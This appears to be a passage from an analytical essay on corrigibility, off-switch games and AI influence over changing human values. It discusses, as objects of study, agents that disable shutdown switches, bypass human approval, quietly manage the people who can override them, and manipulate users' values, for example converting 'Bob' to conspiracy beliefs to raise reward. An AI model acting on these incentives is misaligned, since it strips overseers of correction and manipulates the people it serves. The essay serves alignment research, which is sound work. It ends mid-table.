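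The fourth step needs a qualification, because an agent may know exactly what people value and still be wrong about the facts. The gardening robot could be certain that its owner wants a meadow but not know about a gas pipe under the lawn, and the owner's shout would then be a good reason to stop digging. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) accounts for this by defining a "settled" agent as one that believes human intervention would correct neither its goal nor its mistakes in pursuing it. Only a settled agent has no reason of this kind to defer. An agent's ignorance of facts that people know therefore gives some protection, but this protection also shrinks as the agent learns about the world.

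The fifth step is weaker than it looks. The table compares disabling the switch with being switched off, but the robot could also announce that it plans to watch and leave the switch alone. A rational owner who understood the plan would allow it, since it is worth 9 to them and shutdown is worth 6, so the robot would gain nothing by disabling the switch. Russell makes a similar reply, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the proposed action in an off-switch game. He argues that the agent does better to announce it and let people decide, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

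So an agent resists shutdown early only if it expects people to use the switch mistakenly. Suppose the gardening robot thinks there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off by mistake. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, and disabling it is worth 9. Since people do make mistakes, a realistic agent would often be in this position. The original game lasts only one round, so it leaves out part of the loss from a mistake. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that in a longer game, shutdown would also prevent the agent from learning and acting in later rounds.

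### Does a good prior make this harmless?

If the agent's prior and linking rule are good, it stops deferring because it has correctly learned what people want. By the end of Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot disobeyed only bad orders. An agent with a long future would also have good reason to learn carefully before acting. If it expected to work for a thousand years, an extra year of study would take up about 0.1% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in a thousand chance of doubling the result.

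Russell defends the approach by arguing that an agent with a broad prior would begin cautiously, ask permission and gradually converge on the right values. It could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior had given zero probability to all the reasonable ones. Even if the prior excluded the exact truth, it might include a function so close to it that people got at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

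Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone currently knows how to state would leave the agent with an average utility function far from human values. If somebody did find a perfect rule, it would produce an agent that does what people want but still doesn't let them switch it off. If the programmers then discovered that they had left out a line of code, the agent would not let them add it.

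According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a model of human values that is wrong in a way it can't correct. I think this is right, and the failures caused by misspecified priors in the previous section suggest that this could happen. Neth argues that the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function, and that designers made the agent uncertain to avoid having to specify a reward function. Carey adds that a reliably corrigible agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

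Milli and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. They find that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. This favours overly rich models over overly simple ones. They also prove that a robot acting on its maximum likelihood estimate, the values that best explain the orders so far, should follow the human's first order if any candidate set of values would make that order the best choice. If a robot is inclined to disobey the first order, its model is therefore probably missing something, and the robot can respond by becoming more obedient.

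Even an agent with a good goal might weaken human control. Clark argues that an agent that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but may still have a reason to manage the people who can override it so that they never do. Suppose the agent's goal adds up the welfare of ten million people, ten of whom can override it. If everyone's welfare counts equally and can't fall below zero, taking control of those ten would reduce the total by at most about a millionth. Clark's argument applies to settled agents. An agent that expected human oversight to improve its decisions would have a reason to protect that oversight.

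### When the human and the agent know different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the agent each have private information. They still want the same thing, the human is perfectly rational, giving feedback does not itself reduce utility, and the game lasts one round.

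In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
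|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The person then knows that any request is for modern code, and blocks it only on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though their interests are identical.

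Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal policy for the AI if the human's observations include everything useful in the AI's, and that never deferring is optimal if the AI's observations include everything useful in the human's. The second condition holds for an agent that has learned everything people could tell it about both values and facts. Communication can produce either result, since an AI that can pass on all its observations can always defer, and one that receives all the human's observations never needs to.

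Giving a person more but still incomplete information can make an AI defer less. In a variant of the file game, the person's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Its decision to wait then reveals which code it has, and a better-informed person can make better use of that information.

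Making the AI less informed or giving it a slightly larger set of messages can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes the AI's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. These examples prove that such reversals are possible but do not show how common they would be.

### Deference without uncertainty

Some designs give the agent a reason to defer that doesn't disappear as it learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks four safety objectives above usefulness at the task: deference, keeping the off switch usable, honesty and avoiding irreversible effects, in that order. The deference function gives 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or for switching itself off. Its weight is so large that no gain from the other three objectives and the task could make up for a loss in deference. The agent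 therefore waits however much it knows, which also removes the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

The guarantee holds only if the task's utility is bounded, since an unlimited gain could outweigh any fixed penalty. In longer tasks, the probability of a violation has an upper bound that depends on the errors in what the agent has learned and in its planning. If an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified version will ever break the rules.

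Deference of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result. The same paper proves that an agent can meet the conditions it sets for corrigibility and still do more harm than good, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. Its proof that people benefit on average assumes that they switch the agent off whenever shutdown looks better given what they know, and that shutdown does no harm on average. A tired supervisor who approves everything would violate the first assumption.

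Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They prove that if the human's rationality is limited, an agent remains under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. Some apparent irrationality may come from the way developers collect preferences. If people have to choose between two answers they can't rank, they may choose differently on different days, and an agent could mistake this for error and become less willing to defer.

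The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences. As Benavoli and colleagues explain, Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Incomplete preferences could avoid both problems, because the agent would have no preference between being shut down and carrying on.

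This differs from the indifference methods described earlier, in which the two options have equal utility. A small bonus can make an agent prefer one of two equal options, but it may not help an agent that can't rank them. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music probably still can't if the law firm offers an extra hundred dollars a year. The argument about settled agents assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so, as Clark notes, it doesn't apply to an agent with Thornley's kind of incomplete preferences. Such an agent also needn't be uncertain about its goal. But designers would have to create the right gaps in its preferences, preserve them as it learns, and give it a safe way to choose between options it can't rank.

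### Why the end of deference is not drift

A value learner's original prior and linking rule determine what evidence will make it stop deferring, even though it may then seem to have changed its values, especially to the person whose order it has just ignored. When the robot's standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 through ordinary conditioning, and it stops accepting a loss of 0.05 to wait, it is still maximising the same overall function, so this is a value update. If an engineer had set the standard deviation to 0.5 directly, the robot would behave the same way, but the change would be value drift.

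Stable values and openness to correction are therefore different properties, and an agent can have either without the other.

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay the same | A value learner that still has much to learn, or an agent that ranks deference first | A fully updated agent that thinks people are likely to make mistakes |
| Values drift | An agent with Armstrong's correction terms, which adopts a new goal on an authorised signal | An agent that an intruder has given a new goal, which it now protects |

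An engineer who compares a value learner with its original record might find no drift, either on the day it accepts shutdown or on the day it first refuses. To predict the refusal, the engineer would also need to track how much the agent still expects to gain by waiting for a human decision. In the example with the normal distribution, that expected gain falls from 0.396 to 0.004 while the robot's average estimate of U remains exactly 1.

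## When the human values being learned also change

Most of the models so far assume that the person's values stay fixed while the agent learns them, as the parameter θ does in the assistance game. But people change their minds about what matters, so an agent that sees a new preference has three possible explanations for it. Suppose the gardening robot's owner used to praise the grass and has started praising wild flowers.

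- *The robot's estimate was wrong.* The owner has wanted a meadow all along.
- *The owner's values changed.* The owner took up beekeeping over the winter and no longer cares for lawns.
- *The robot changed the owner's values.* It showed the owner pictures of meadows every morning until they wanted one.

In the first case, the robot should condition on the new evidence as before. New behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the old estimate was wrong. Like the people in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the owner may still be learning how to act on fixed values, and may water less after discovering that the plants were overwatered.

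### Tracking values that move

In the second case, the robot should follow the change, and it can do so by ordinary conditioning if its candidates specify dates. It then asks whether the owner wants a lawn tonight, tomorrow night and so on, rather than just whether the owner wants a lawn. Its linking rule includes the chance that the owner's wishes change from one night to the next.

Suppose there are only two candidates, lawn and meadow. As before, each remark about flowers or grass shifts the odds between them by a factor of eight. A robot that assumes fixed values starts at even odds and hears twenty remarks in favour of the grass. If the owner then switches to praising flowers, the robot needs more than twenty such remarks before it favours the meadow. A robot that allows a 1% chance that the owner's values change each night reaches about 87% for the meadow after three remarks praising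 flowers.

The second robot's probabilities can seem to change without evidence because they are about what the owner wants at different times. If the robot is certain that the owner wants a lawn tonight, it assigns only a 99% probability to the owner wanting one tomorrow. This isn't value drift, because the robot had a separate probability for each claim from the start.

If the robot assumes that its owner's values change too quickly, it will mistake a careless remark for a change in values, and if it assumes they change too slowly, it will keep serving values the owner gave up long ago. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for human moral feedback, which varies over time, and criticises applications that rely on people's preferences at a single point in time.

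*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preferences to change from round to round but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game begins. The assistant therefore has to track changing preferences that its actions cannot influence.

The third case breaks that restriction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift was still present 14 days later. An agent whose goal is to satisfy whatever its user comes to want can succeed by changing what the user wants. This resembles riggable learning, except that the agent changes the user's wants themselves, whereas the drone that pestered its customer changed only what the customer said, which is evidence of those wants.

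### A model in which rewards can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this third case. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards from one fixed reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

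- a set of states, S;
- a set of cognitive states, Θ, which cover anything in the person that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ.

The agent's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function assigns a reward to every step, including steps at which the person has a different reward function. The model is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have.

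In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to or keeps his original outlook.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | 10 | −100 |
| By Bob's influenced values | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best by both standards, so the designers have to choose a rule for scoring whole histories.

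Carroll and colleagues prove that once this choice is made, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function. The agent's overall goal then stays the same however much Bob changes, just as W stayed the same when a value learner conditioned on evidence, so an engineer who checked the agent for value drift would find none.

### Scoring each moment as the person feels it

The most natural rule may be to let Bob judge each moment by the values he has at that moment, and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The totals below start with the original Bob.

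| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

If there are three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted. His objection counts only on the first step, because after that he no longer objects.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that Bob really is better off if the numbers are right, but only by assuming that rewards can be added across time and that Bob's two sets of values share a scale. The model has no rule for limiting changes to that scale, so the original Bob could block the conversion by raising his objection from −100 to −10,000, and the influenced Bob could then raise his own score in reply.

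A second example shows more clearly that real-time reward relies on a common scale. Under a person's original values, inaction is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. Under their influenced values, inaction is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. Both versions of the person agree that the system should never influence them. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing real-time reward therefore favors influence, against the preference of both versions, because the influenced values score both actions higher.

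### Freezing the original values

Designers could instead score every step by the values the person had at the start. The system would then leave the original Bob as he is. But if somebody else converts Bob before the system first interacts with him, it will show him conspiracy content forever and convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will ask to stay that way.

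Lock-in can also stop ordinary growth. One of their examples is a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if Charlie was about to start questioning them. In another, a robot and a person cook together in a video game, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the person initially cares only about serving finished dishes, the robot has a reason to stop them from putting onions in a pot, because they might come to enjoy it.

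An agent judged only by a person's original values can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it, and each further step as a poet will be worth −10 to him. By his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this destroys the ambition it was trying to fulfil.

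Real-time reward does the opposite with Derek and leaves him alone. So each rule respects one man's wish to be left alone and overrides the other's. But Derek's case is less clear than Bob's, since Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy. Carroll and colleagues count pushing him as a failure but acknowledge that readers may disagree with their judgments.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

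To say that an AI system has influenced someone, we need to know how that person would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues use the course their values would have taken if the system had done nothing. In symbols, a policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction),

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition includes accidental side effects. It also includes preventing a change, so a system that keeps a converted Bob converted is influencing him, because he would have recovered if left alone.

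What counts as inaction is often unclear. A social media feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers have compared recommendation systems with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and the choice of baseline could change how they judge the same system.

### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column shows where doing nothing is often the only policy the objective allows.

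| Objective | Whose values judge each step | What goes wrong | Often only inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | It pays to create a person who gives high scores, as with Bob | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | No |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, or a later self who is miserable, as with Derek | No |
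| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | It still pushes Derek, and it gives up on improving the values people would have reached anyway | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI must leave the course of their values unchanged | It rules out helpful influence too | Yes |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable | No |
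| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | They may choose badly, and pursuing that version's values may still destroy them | No |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | A single version can veto an action | Yes |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to change the human's values. With Bob, it favours conversion even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores that step at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at 10. In a more ordinary case, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the system maximises her final satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than keeping her on the diet. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

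The two objectives marked "yes" are too cautious. The constrained objective leads to inaction in all five worked examples, and ParetoUD does so in four.

### Why a longer horizon encourages influence

Bob's conversion became worthwhile only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It covers finite, deterministic cases with two reward functions, in which the agent can reach a point where one action permanently changes the person's values. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

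The proof compares a one-off loss with a gain that keeps growing. Suppose that changing someone's values first loses 60 units of reward but then raises their reward from 3 to 4 per step. The gain equals the loss after 60 further steps, and over any longer period the change increases total reward. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same comparison explains it.

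Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may not, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let the system learn how to make its users addicted.

It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A recommender may pick one video at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy a long-range planner would choose.

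### Influence that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, tries to allow good influence without deciding whose values are right. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

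Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of Taylor, including the one who is stuck, agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the objective permits persuasion towards either career. It doesn't compare scores between versions, so the scores don't need a common scale.

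Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the condition is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. That seems right, but their further claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong. Inaction always passes the first test, since it is as good as itself, but in Taylor's case it fails the second because both forms of persuasion beat it.

The condition also gives a veto to every version of Bob that some policy could produce, even those who never come to exist. One of these is the conspiracy theorist Bob would become only if the system manipulated him. If he would have hated a lesson in spotting fabricated evidence, the condition would forbid the system from teaching it to the original Bob.

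### Can the structure of the problem show which influence is acceptable?

Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no general formula for separating good influence from bad. To support this, they replace the story about Bob with one about Diana and keep the numbers the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

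The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so any objective that depends only on these leads to the same policy for Bob and Diana. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, that policy is wrong for one of them.

This is mathematically true, because identical inputs give identical outputs. How much it matters depends on whether the two cases should be treated differently, and nudging Diana could be paternalistic. One could also reply that the model leaves out the facts that matter. If the state recorded that the content shown to Bob was false, or that Diana had hired the trainer to nag her, the two cases would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant in practice. This leaves a weaker claim, that a richer description could distinguish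 Bob from Diana, but someone would have to decide which facts to add and how to weight them, because the rewards and transitions don't determine that.

Some of the missing facts concern how a change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on conversations in which AI assistants may undermine their users' autonomy, gives criteria for distinguishing genuine moral learning from the inappropriate adoption of an AI's values. It counts as learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically their own, even if they end up with a new position. Two users could start with the same values and change them in the same way, one by reflecting and the other by giving in. A model that records only the values before and after would represent both users identically. Procedural accounts of legitimacy start from such differences in how values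 change.

### Proposals that add a further standard

Kanwal and Tran add several such facts as limits on what an agent may do to a person. One limit is that the agent must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This limit separates the two cases, at least if the conspiracy theories are false, because Diana's workout doesn't depend on deceiving her.

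Two of their other limits work less well for Bob. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back with their final values, should not much prefer a readily available alternative. A converted Bob would easily meet this requirement, so it has the same weakness as final reward. *Bounded influence* restricts how far and how fast the person's preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them. The baseline need not be inaction; for an educational system, it could be a human tutor. But the formula compares average preferences under the two policies, so, like the expectation test, it can miss large effects. If an agent pushed a moderate voter to the far left or far right based on a coin toss, the average could stay in the middle. The definition of influence used by Carroll and colleagues would detect this because it compares whole distributions.

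Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They conclude that designers need to make further value judgments about which changes count as improvements.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry more about assistants that hold people back. In their model, V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. Leaving out other people's influence, they change at the rates

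dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its picture of them, w is how quickly the user adapts to conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If conditions move at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by

v × (α + λ) / (λw).

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and a speed of 0.002 per step, a user without an assistant trails by 0.04. An assistant with α = 0.1 doubles that gap to 0.08, because its model of the user is always slightly out of date. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the gap falls to 0.048.

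Sudden changes do more damage. In a simulation, a large shock moved the best values far from the users' own. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 failed to recover. They also kept relying on their assistants, because people in this model use an assistant that matches their values even if those values no longer suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should influence its user less, and update faster, when the user is far from E.

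This lock-in occurs without any incentive for it, since the assistants in the model don't plan to keep anyone the same. But the result follows largely from assuming that the assistant can pull the user only towards the past and that moving towards E always makes the user better off. Suppose everyone around Bob takes up conspiracy theories, so that sharing them is the easiest way to get along. E then moves towards the conspiracy theories, and Bob's original values count as a failure to adapt. An assistant that followed the suggested rule would weaken its pull just when its out-of-date picture of Bob might have helped him resist. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is always right, and they note that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity. But to use their rule, an assistant would need to know which changes in the environment a person should follow.

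## What makes a change of values legitimate

If people have a correct utility function, a change in someone's values is an improvement when it moves those values closer to that function. An assistant that knew the function could judge every change by it. Without such a function, the assistant needs another way to distinguish learning to love music from being brainwashed.

### Is there a correct function to learn?

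Papers on value learning often mean different things by the "correct" utility function. Armstrong uses the word in a deliberately thin sense, in which a moral fact is any fact that the designers programmed the agent to treat as relevant to its morality. If they program the gardening robot to go by its owner's remarks, those remarks are moral facts for the robot. They could instead choose the phases of the moon, and the robot would then be correct to plant by them.

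A moral realist believes that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone programs or prefers, and might well call the moon-watching robot badly mistaken. Armstrong grants that a realist would change his formula, replacing the probability that the agent counts a utility function as correct with the probability that the function is right. He keeps his own version because an agent could have any motivation, and so could ignore the true morality even if there is one.

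Assistance games take a position between these two. The correct function is the one a particular person has, so a badly designed linking rule can get it wrong. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that the person may not have a utility function. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which function someone has, but not about whether they have one. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no right answer. A utility function puts every outcome in a single order, so if Berlin was right, the function the robot is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

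Suppose the robot's owner wants a lawn for the grandchildren and a meadow for the bees, can't rank them, and picks each about half the time when asked. Every candidate utility function ranks the lawn above the meadow, below it, or equal to it. The robot will probably conclude that they are equal and plant whichever is a penny cheaper, though the owner may not agree that a penny should decide the choice.

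Designers could have the robot keep the two objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on both. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because the robot still has to choose one garden to plant. To choose, it must weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time.

Spizzirri's objection depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed. It also counts against the standard assistance game more than against value learning in general. Designers could include candidate preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, in line with Benavoli and colleagues' work on incomplete preferences. The robot could then learn that its owner can't rank the two gardens, but it would still have to decide what to plant.

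Moral realism wouldn't remove the difficulty. Spizzirri points out that realists disagree about which moral facts there are, and that designers would still need to know whether an estimate had tracked those facts or only a biased sample of human behaviour. Saying that a person's deepest values never change doesn't help much either. Someone who comes to love poetry may have wanted pleasure all along, but if "pleasure" covers whatever they end up liking, we can't use it to predict whether they will come to like jazz. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) rejects both the idea that people's underlying utilities stay the same and the idea that there is one true utility function.

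Spizzirri wants systems that can revise the framework through which they understand values, not just the data they feed into it. Under the definitions of value update and value drift, such a revision would count as drift, so someone would have to decide which drift to allow.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Three cases from the AI alignment literature help to compare possible standards.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert a friend took him to. He suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but he eventually comes to love jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few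 weeks later they are obsessed with jazz, and they go to concerts and read books about it.

All three end up with the same new value, so whether it is good to love jazz can't be what separates them. Five standards might:

- *Evidence:* the change follows from what the person has learned, given what they already valued.
- *The earlier self:* the person would have approved of the change beforehand.
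- *The later self:* the person approves of it looking back.
- *The process:* the change came about in an acceptable way.
- *Authorisation:* someone entitled to make the change made it or permitted it.

| Standard | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Passes, if he had the taste all along | Fails | Weak support |
| Earlier self | Passes | Fails, if she would have objected to the methods | No clear view |
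| Later self | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Process | Passes | Fails | Partly passes |
| Authorisation | Passes | Fails, unless joining counts as consent | Depends on what Finley agreed to |

### Evidence about a taste that may not exist yet

Suppose each of the three starts with a 30% chance of having an undiscovered taste for jazz. Weeks of careful listening lead 90% of people who have the taste to love jazz, and 20% of those who don't. When Daniel comes to love jazz, the probability that he had the taste all along rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. The cult gets everybody to love jazz, so Elsa's new love of it is no evidence of whether she had the taste, and the probability stays at 30%. If the recommender gets 95% of people with the taste and 70% of those without it to love jazz, the probability for Finley rises only to about 37%.

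This calculation assumes that there was already a fact about each person's taste to discover. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that casts doubt on this assumption. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from values he already had, he has only worked out the consequences of who he already was. If it doesn't, it came by accident or from outside, and he didn't bring it about himself. A value learner with a fixed prior is always in the first case, because its overall function already determines everything it could come to favour.

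Callard's solution is to judge the earlier self by the later one. Daniel doesn't love jazz yet, but when he tries to hear what his friend hears, he succeeds or fails by the standards of someone who does. His present desires and beliefs can still explain his actions, so this doesn't require the future to cause the past. Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) uses "proleptic" for the reasons of someone who pursues a value while knowing that they don't fully appreciate it. Such a person can be rational even though learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values they already have.

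Daniel's change would therefore count as rational, and Elsa's would not, because she did not work her way towards the value. Outside influence alone doesn't disqualify a change, since Callard thinks aspirants rely heavily on teachers and mentors who already love what the aspirants are trying to love. People can also change their own values without aspiring to anything. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of taking a drug that reduces a craving for alcohol. Finley didn't start with a hunch about jazz, but might have become an aspirant once they began seeking out concerts and books.

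*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no real reason to take them up. This objection is fair for someone with no interest in jazz, but less convincing for Daniel, because his curiosity is an ordinary motive. Curiosity alone may not explain weeks of effort, however.

Aspiration also takes time in a way that value learning does not. Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Many people believe opera is valuable without caring about it themselves. A value learner has no such gap, because a candidate utility function gets more weight in the agent's decisions as soon as its probability rises. The model therefore has no equivalent of the weeks Daniel spent trying to stay awake.

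### Asking the person before and after

The earlier self may not know enough to approve or disapprove of a change in values. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach people what something is like, which nobody can know without the experience, and they change what people care about. Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary illustrates the first. Mary knows all the science of colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves.

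Paul thinks that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. Someone who decides whether to have a child based on what they think it will be like can't assign that outcome even an approximate value, so they aren't choosing rationally. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help because they also require a value for each outcome. Prospective parents could go by statistics on how satisfied other parents are, but then they would have to ignore their own feelings about having children.

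A choice can still be rational on other grounds. Paul notes that people often used to have children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm. Small gambles, such as trying an unfamiliar food for fun, may also be reasonable, and Daniel's first few concerts could count as such gambles. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang disputes the wider claim and argues that experiences that change people raise no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. If Paul is right, however, the reflection principle for value refinement has a limit. The principle requires an agent to have expectations about how it will value things later, and people may have no reasonable expectations about some experiences.

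The later self knows what the experience is like but may approve of it only because the experience changed that self. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires and tell you it is wonderful, but becoming vampires may have changed the standards they judge it by.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines this problem in government policy. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to choose a particular option, without removing any of the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew's counterexample is Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If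 she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But this is a bad reason to conceive now.

A rule that requires approval both before and after the change handles Deborah's case, since she would object beforehand, but it fails in a case that Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent. A person values both parenthood and a child-free life highly, and slightly prefers parenthood. If they adopt, they will value both much less but still prefer being a parent. They would approve of adopting both before and after, yet they seem better off staying child-free.

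Pettigrew's solution is for a person to choose on behalf of all their selves, scoring each possible life by a weighted average of the values they would hold at different times in that life. In the table, the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. Happy Parent is someone who now prefers to remain child-free but would love being a parent.

| | Present scores: child-free / parent | Scores after adopting: child-free / parent | Weighted score: child-free | Weighted score: parent |
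|---|---|---|---|---|
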